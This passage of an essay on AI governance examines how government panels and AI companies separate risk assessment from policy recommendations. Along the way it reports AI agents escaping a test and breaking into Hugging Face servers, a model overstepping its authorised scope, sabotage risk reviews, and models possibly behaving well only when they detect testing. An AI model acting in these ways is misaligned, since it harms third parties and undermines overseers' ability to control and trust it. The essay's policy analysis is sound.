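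| UN scientific panel | 40 members | The General Assembly appoints them and can end the panel | Member states |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | The European Commission selects them | The Commission |
| California working group | Academics and policy researchers | The governor asked for the report | The legislature and the governor |
| IPCC, for comparison | Scientists | Delegates approve the summary line by line | Member governments |

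### The British and American institutes

The UK government's founding paper for the AI Security Institute gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper said that the institute was not a regulator, would not determine regulation and would not try to designate any system as "safe". Ministers wanted AI systems tested inside government partly because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge.

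That division of labour seems to have lasted. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, meant to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe". It claimed no power to license or block a model, but it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tested leading models before their release. It also said that working closely with developers let it support their safety decisions. Its access depends on the developers' cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

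Some of the AI Security Institute's work comes close to policy. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year, said the science was too young for a test to certify a system as safe. But staff had begun to identify capability thresholds that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk". Whoever drafts such a threshold is proposing when somebody should act, although it binds nobody until a minister or a company adopts it.

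The institute planned three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, one to two weeks of closer work, and several weeks with outside experts or trials on volunteers. A worrying result in one tier leads to the next, so staff have to judge which results are worrying. A developer that grants access two weeks before launch leaves little time for the third tier.

The published version of the institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview took no position on the model's release. But the institute's Chief Technology Officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI Adviser, so she can tell him what a test found and, in her other role, advise him on what to do about it. This arrangement is quick and proper, but outsiders cannot separate the assessment from the recommendation.

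The US government acted more visibly on the same model. At the *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* on 1 July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government "took away" Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and had restored access the night before. He did not say what evidence officials had relied on, so the British tests may have played no part.

The US testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Like its British counterpart, it has no power over model releases. Lutnick's department also told it to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American technology, so it has a policy position to defend, which the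 British institute does not.

In September 2025 the centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When it used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick announced the results and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. That conclusion depended not only on the test results but also on how much a buyer valued low prices or the freedom to run a model on its own machines. The President's AI Action Plan had already asked the centre to study Chinese models, including how far they repeated the Chinese government's views. Because officials had chosen that question, the centre's researchers could serve a policy even by answering it accurately.

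### A report that governments can read in draft but cannot veto

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, but no single government oversees it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has ultimate responsibility for the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to the nominees of countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers consider this feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

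The nominees gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. Unlike an IPCC delegate, a nominee cannot hold up the text by objecting to a sentence. The writers therefore avoid the kind of bargaining that removed the income charts in Berlin, but any government can later dismiss the result because it never agreed to any of it.

The writers' independence also depends on people who work closely with governments and companies. The UK institute supplies part of the secretariat. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio sits on the institute's advisory board and co-chairs the UN panel. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when few people know the subject well, but they make it more likely that several bodies will share blind spots.

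Bengio and colleagues say they want to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not say which error is worse.

Elsewhere the scientists are less reserved, writing that if AI is to realise its full potential, "risks must be effectively managed". Hardly anyone would disagree, partly because the sentence leaves open which risks, how well and at whose expense. A hurried reader could also mistake a politician's view for the scientists' finding. In a foreword to the same document, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, who is entitled to recommend policies, calls fair access to computing power and responsible openness of models essential.

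At least one outlet did report recommendations. IISD, a research institute that covers sustainable development, wrote that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk and "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content. The mistake is understandable, because everybody wants to stop attacks, and so a researcher's statement that several imperfect safeguards together stop more attacks than one reads as advice. But the statement doesn't cover what each extra safeguard would cost or who would pay, and a government has to know both before it adopts any of them.

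### Dobbe's objection to the technical framing

A report that makes no recommendations can still influence policy through its choice of subject. Roel Dobbe made this criticism of the first edition in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), arguing that the report's focus on technical fixes frustrated efforts to deal with safety comprehensively. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, its managers and the rules they work under.

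Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, and 99% of its summaries are accurate. Managers then cut the time that doctors have for reading the original notes, so nobody catches the errors in the other 1%. The hospital is now less safe, even though the model is as reliable as before. A minister who hears only about the model's error rate will probably consider funding a better model. If she also hears about the doctors' workload, she might regulate staffing instead.

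Dobbe acknowledged that the report mentioned the need for system safety, but he complained that the point was missing from the executive summary, which is as far as many policymakers read. He also objected that the writers listed risks without explaining how they had chosen them. He referred to the report's "recommendations", although the British government had promised that the report would make none.

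The second edition partly answers Dobbe. It has sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient, and it lists him among its informal reviewers, though that does not mean he was satisfied. But it also narrows its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable systems, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition covered. Its writers explain that they consulted widely and wanted to complement other assessments, including the UN panel's. That explanation addresses Dobbe's complaint about unexplained choices better than his complaint about framing.

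He is right that a technical framing can hide options from a minister. But his alternative is hard to carry out, because researchers can test a model in a fortnight but can rarely run an experiment on a hospital. Broad reports on whole systems would therefore have to rely on weaker evidence. The UN panel has since agreed with him in principle, writing that evaluators must examine the deployed system with its tools, environment and users, "not the model alone".

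### The UN panel's independence from governments

The UN General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three years from a list that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join.

The Assembly gave governments no right to approve what the panel writes. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries.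 This process takes six to seven years per cycle for climate and about three for biodiversity, whereas the UN's AI panel has to report every year.

Publishing faster leaves less time for review. Oweke notes that the longer cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the UN panel's short thematic briefs will get less scrutiny than its annual reports. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the July briefing that the members wrote their first report in about a month and a half. The resolution left the panel's working procedures vague because governments could not agree on them.

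The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested giving a separate advisory council the chance to review the panel's annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. This might have been a workable compromise, but the General Assembly's resolution created no such council.

Governments still have some control. They appoint the panel's members, and in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027 they may reconsider whether the panel should continue. No government can delete a sentence from its reports, but the panel could lose its mandate if it offended many of them. The panel is also not fully independent of companies. Nearly everyone in the negotiations wanted it to be, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The resolution encourages private donors to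 support the panel, provided their contributions are public.

### Does "needed" amount to a recommendation?

At the briefing, reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. The Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work. He said people who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summaries had advised a clean separation between evidence and preferences. Ressa added that this was why officials in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report.

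The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains statements ranging from plain assessment to plain recommendation, although the panel's members call the report "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

| What the panel wrote | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| Without independent outside testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" | Assessment |
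| Wider access to computing power, regional development and more languages "would reduce dependency for lagging countries" | Conditional advice, for anyone who wants less dependency |
| Evaluation and governance are falling behind, "creating an urgent need for standards" | Conditional advice with the goal left out |
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Recommendation |

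The statement about standards becomes conditional advice again if a reader adds the goal, such as comparing test results between companies. A government could accept that goal and still prefer to wait, because a standard written this year might not suit next year's systems.

In discussing how to protect children from harmful chatbots, the panel noted that banning minors from generative AI altogether would also cut them off from useful applications in education and health, and would do nothing for adults. It then went beyond findings about that one option and wrote that legal incentives were needed, although a legislature might have preferred better enforcement of existing consumer law, or voluntary standards. The panel also wrote that AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, are a change that "demands action", and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take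 account of who controls the agents.

So the report does contain recommendations, but they are broad and don't specify a bill, a penalty or an agency. A strict reader would say that a few sentences exceed the mandate, though a more lenient one would point out that they leave governments almost as free as before. Under IPCC-style approval, some delegate would probably have questioned the word "needed" by asking who needed it and for what. The UN panel's independence from governments protected it against political deletions, but also meant that nobody outside the panel was there to make it follow its own rule.

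The panel's account of the evidence dilemma also leans further towards acting early than Bengio and colleagues' does. In the executive summary, the panel warns that by the time evidence exists "it might be too late" to act on it, but says little about the harm of acting early on a mistaken view. At the briefing, Ressa was more even-handed, saying that policy fails when policymakers wait for evidence and also when they act without any.

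Summaries push the text further towards advice. UN India's *AI explained* says the panel found stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards to be "needed". The panel had said something close to this about standards, but on evaluation it had mostly described what was missing and the consequences. Anyone who read only the explainer would think the panel had recommended a programme of action.

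### The Secretary-General and the Global Dialogue

Secretary-General António Guterres was free to urge governments to act, and when he introduced the report he told them, "do not wait" (see also UN News, 2026). He argued that governments and the public will lose influence over the outcome if AI keeps developing before countries agree on common rules. He left before the co-chairs spoke, saying he did so out of respect for the panel's independence.

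The report supports part of Guterres's message with evidence that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the means to test them. It cannot show that acting now is better than acting next year, because that also depends on how much harm a premature rule would do. Guterres chose between the risks of acting too early and acting too late, which a political leader may do. But he did so at the report's launch, minutes before its authors spoke, so some of the audience may have attributed his choice to the scientists.

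Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing" would happen at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week, which overstated the Dialogue's powers. The General Assembly set it up as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons, for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write a summary and are to consult governments on "common understandings" before the second Dialogue, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists for May 2027 in New York. The UN has carefully separated the scientists from the politicians, but neither group can make binding rules, so these will have to come from national governments or from a treaty that they negotiate.

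### The EU's qualified alert

European law gives scientists a more direct route to a decision-maker. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission selects the members for their expertise, and the implementing rules allow up to 60. Members must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests, and they may not take instructions from anyone.

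Article 90 allows this panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for the extra duties the law places on models with "systemic risk". The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the developer.

Suppose a company trains a model using fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities. The model then turns out to be unusually good at breaking into networks when given more time on each problem. The procedure could run as follows.

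1. Panel members collect test results and conclude that the model may be as capable as those above the line.
2. If they need information that only the developer has, they can ask the Commission to request it.
3. They send a reasoned alert to the AI Office.
4. The Commission informs the board of member states' representatives. It may then demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as one with systemic risk.
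5. If an evaluation gives rise to serious concern, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The word "may" in the last two steps leaves the decision to the Commission. It has to consider the alert but can decline to act on it, for instance because the model has few users in Europe. The panel's influence comes from putting its reasons on record, because officials who ignored an alert would have to explain their decision if the model later caused harm.

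An alert is hard to classify under the definitions used so far. It looks like an assessment, because the experts state what they suspect and why. But they send one only when they think the Commission should investigate, so it is also a recommendation to investigate, though not a recommendation about what to do afterwards. Legislators have already decided which suspicions deserve attention, much as a company does when it adopts an if-then commitment, so the experts have a narrower question to answer. They still have to decide how much evidence amounts to a "reason to suspect". An expert who fears missing a dangerous model will require less evidence than one who fears burdening the developer of a harmless model.

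### California's principles

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for expert advice on what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led a working group that published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The group offered principles that legislators could draw on but declined to argue for or against any particular bill.

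In its principles, the group favoured making developers disclose more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of incidents and having outsiders check companies' claims. By the definitions used here, these are recommendations about what kind of law to pass, but not about which text to pass. The group could reasonably go beyond neutral findings because the governor had asked for guidance and had made clear that he wanted some form of safeguard.

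The group's decision not to endorse particular bills had a practical advantage. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already working on a successor, SB 53. If the group had endorsed it, opponents could have dismissed the report as part of his campaign. Wiener amended the bill to fit the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits, although the group had written favourably of third-party evaluation, so the legislature evidently felt free to adopt only some of the group's principles. Newsom's office said when announcing the law that it built on the report's "recommendations".

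## How do AI companies divide the work?

California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can read how each company plans to use test results when deciding whether to release a model. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), safety staff test models and advise senior executives, who make the decision. The companies differ in how much of this process they disclose.

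| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety staff, including a group outside the team that builds the model |
| Who judges whether a model meets a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named; councils review the response |
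| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the reports | Staff who write the response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body, such as an internal council |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its general powers | Not named |
| What the company publishes | Test results and reasons for the release decision, with redactions | Redacted Risk Reports and system cards | Model cards and some longer safety reports |

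### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most detailed of the three procedures. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause it: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one that reaches Critical could create an unprecedented danger.

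If the company in the release example used OpenAI's procedure, the finding about novices would travel like this.

1. Staff run automated tests with cut-off scores that they set in advance, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for slower tests, such as a laboratory trial.
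3. If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways it could still cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards and different conditions of release.
5. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

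OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both assesses and recommends. It has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase OpenAI does not define numerically. The group also considers whether other developers already offer models with the same capability. That is reasonable, but it means that a finding that might otherwise look purely technical depends partly on what competitors offer.

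The group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and can reappoint anyone they like. They can also make decisions without consulting the group. Bimber's argument about Congress suggests that advisers in this position will find it hard to keep telling their leaders unwelcome things.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major release decisions, but not what its advisory group recommended to the chief executive. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, but outsiders cannot tell whether he followed it.

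### A framework under revision

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical threshold, and to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rules did not keep up with events. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet tougher security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the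 model.

Later that month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Much of it dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, before the rewrite was finished, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards the company thought such a model needed. OpenAI can therefore argue that it specified safeguards, as its rules required, but it did so when it already had a finished model to judge by them and a release to prepare. The Red Book's committee had wanted agencies to write their guidelines in advance to avoid this situation.

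The clearest change since August is that reviews now start earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before each stage, from training to public release. Earlier review makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because the agents did their damage during a test, so a check before release would have come too late.

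The November post also leaves the advisory group's role less certain. Staff "may" take their determinations to the group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group received a report on every model the rules covered. This could be loose wording in a general description, or fewer decisions may now reach the group. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full replacement, so the 2025 framework remains the best guide to who decides. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its testers, the preparedness team, in July, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company replied that the team still existed.

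### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version used in 2025, this officer and the chief executive judged together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the directors.

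Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, appears to leave the same two people in charge but gives them more to decide. Under the old if-then commitments, their finding that a model had crossed a threshold also determined how the company had to respond. Now staff describe the overall risk in a Risk Report, and the company's leaders decide what to do about it. This is closer to Weber's division of labour, because the assessment no longer determines the response, but it also restrains the leaders less.

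Anthropic tried to make up for this with outside scrutiny. When it introduced version 3.0, it promised that, in certain circumstances, outside experts without major conflicts of interest would read the Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish a review.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Staff run "early warning" tests, with alert scores low enough that a model should set off an alert before it reaches a critical level. After an alert, staff write a response plan. The February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an appropriate governance body to approve the plan, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council at Google. If a model reaches a critical level, one of these bodies must also find the safety case adequate before general release.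 In September 2025 DeepMind extended this kind of review to large internal deployments of models that might greatly speed up AI research.

According to DeepMind's reports on its Gemini models, a group outside the development team runs some of the tests before release, keeps the questions secret and gives the team only general conclusions. This safeguard prevents the developers from training a model to answer those particular questions.

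It is harder to find out what the councils do with the results. The framework does not specify which council handles which case, how its members vote or who can overrule them. When DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it disclosed that the model had set off an early warning about help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution and released the model. It did not disclose whether anybody on a council had argued for waiting.

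### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of the story, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in its November post on managing risk that it had held the model back.

In tests, the model sometimes did things that nobody had authorised. The published accounts do not give the rate, the tasks or the worst case, all of which matter. An agent asked to repair one program might tidy up a neighbouring file, or it might use somebody else's password. If it oversteps once in 10,000 tasks and customers give it a million tasks a day, it will overstep 100 times a day. Researchers can estimate the rate and describe the incidents, but somebody else has to judge whether 100 a day is too many.

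Nobody has published what staff advised. Under the 2025 framework, the finding would count against "instruction alignment", OpenAI's term for the claim that a model consistently follows its instructions, even vague ones. Staff can use this claim to argue that a highly capable model will not cause severe harm on its own. The Safety Advisory Group might have advised against release, asked for more tests, or suggested releasing the model to a few customers. Leaders might also have decided before the group met.

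OpenAI has spoken about the decision as a company and has not said who made it. Under its own rules, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated.

This case suggests that OpenAI will give up a planned launch after a bad test, but it doesn't prove that the company's advisory system works. The same events would have followed if Altman had accepted his advisers' recommendation, been more cautious than they were, or mainly feared another scandal so soon after Hugging Face. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the group's recommendation and the name of the person who acted on it, neither of which would help an attacker or a competitor much.

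### What outside reviewers add

Outside reviewers can ask for a better test without taking a position on whether a model should be released. They did so before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Because such a release is irreversible, OpenAI's staff first tried to make the larger model dangerous by training it further to be as good as possible at biology and cyber tasks, then tested the result. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold.

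OpenAI had asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned its authors for an hour. According to OpenAI's system card for the models, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. It added training data about fixing failed laboratory procedures, wrote a new test on the same subject, which could not have been in the model's training data, and replaced an outdated virology test. It explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations.

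- The reviewers wanted all the tests of the model as an agent repeated with methods that let it use more computing power per task. OpenAI had tried this on some of the tests, found small gains and did not repeat the rest.
- They wanted OpenAI to drop a threshold based on a set of questions about laboratory protocols, which covered real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI checked the questions and kept them, partly so that it could compare the model with earlier ones.
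- They wanted comparisons only with closed models that did not refuse to answer, because a refusal looks like ignorance in the scores. OpenAI replied that a preliminary analysis with few refusals had shown real differences in ability, and that it had explained the problem wherever it could not remove the refusals.

The first two replies are reasonable but would be easier to accept from someone with no product to release. OpenAI disclosed the weakness in the third case, so readers can discount the comparison. It also published the requests it had declined, so people can at least argue about those, but they can't argue about any advice its own staff gave.

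METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model deliberately undermines the people using it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and revised it after comments from METR and from an internal team assigned to find flaws in the argument. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it did not accept every step of the reasoning. In 2026 it also agreed with the overall conclusion of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, but wanted Anthropic to investigate more thoroughly whether the model was behaving well because it could tell it was being tested. A reader who saw only Anthropic's conclusion and METR's agreement would miss this weakness in the argument, which may matter more for the next model.

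METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, because it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

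*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

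Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody could measure the speed-up that precisely. METR also published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treated the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Given that uncertainty, anyone reassured by "not yet by a factor of 2" is relying more on the phrasing than on the evidence. METR could point this out only because it had seen both versions.

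METR cannot declare that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that on her reading the company had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

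### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who gets a finished model two weeks before launch can test what it does but learns little about how the company trained it or which warnings staff ignored. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI.

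On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi's account of the announcement, includes the terms of the agreements.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
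| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This is considerably more access than most evaluators have had. The organisations will see unreleased models and, depending on the task, training data and monitoring records. But they will see much less than an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages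 and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It is fair to expect some trial and error, but Altman had promised "employee-like access" without mentioning a trial period. That promise is harder to keep than the one OpenAI made in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked the programme to the accord.

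As thezvi points out, none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and this gap may be more serious than the missing Slack account. Outsiders will therefore not learn whether the Safety Advisory Group saw a particular finding, or whether the chief executive took its advice. Transluce may come closest to filling the gap, as it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second study in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

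Less is known about Anthropic's embedded evaluators. McCandlish did not name them or give a starting date in his post. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and interviewed about 15 employees, but McCandlish explained that this work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it.

### Pay, secrecy and control over publication

Advisers who work for an AI company, or need its permission to do their work, have reasons to soften what they say even if nobody asks them to. Many employees own shares, so delaying a profitable model may lose money for the researcher who recommends it and for her colleagues. Outside evaluators can have similar interests. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a conflict of interest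 when its client might buy it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still needs their models, data and staff time, and a company that disliked one report could refuse to help with the next.

This pressure can affect research as well as recommendations. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had studied the economic effects of AI at OpenAI, left in September 2025. According to a WIRED report that December, he told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Unnamed sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses.

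OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should also build solutions because it was putting AI into the world and not just studying it. A spokesman told WIRED that the team did rigorous work to help the public and policymakers understand AI's effects, including possible disruption. Outsiders cannot check the sources' claim because they cannot see the papers that OpenAI chose not to publish. Kwon's position is sensible for a company that wants to be useful, but a researcher who finds a problem that nobody at the company can yet solve could wait a long time to publish. If enough findings are delayed, a minister who reads only OpenAI's published research will get a slanted picture, even if every paper is sound. A company that publishes selectively can therefore mislead people much as Pielke's stealth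 advocate does, but without intending to.

Employees also have to keep secrets, which can be hard to tell apart from safety findings. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property.

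Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a statement in which OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company gave no details, so the public cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI acted properly, employees who deal with evaluators now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over something they may not be able to identify, and some will say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving staff and embedded evaluators a written list of what staff may tell evaluators without asking first.

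Companies can also control what evaluators publish. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish claims based on conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal.

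Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said that the information was commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would help others go faster too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is a good one if the details would help competitors, but readers cannot judge that without seeing them. Both reasons also support the same redactions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it removed for each.

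METR handled the redactions about as well as it could, disclosing that Anthropic had used its right to redact and publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers who trust METR can accept its conclusions, but other researchers cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic could let a second evaluator examine the same evidence in confidence and publish whether it agreed. This would test METR's reasoning without giving competitors new information.

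## What is gained and lost when researchers recommend policies?

METR usually tells a company what its tests found and lets the company decide how to respond. Apollo went further in 2025, when it advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Some fear that making recommendations will lose them things that are hard to win back, such as one political party's trust or access to unreleased models, while others fear that nobody will act on their findings without a recommendation.

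### Does advocacy cost scientists the public's trust?

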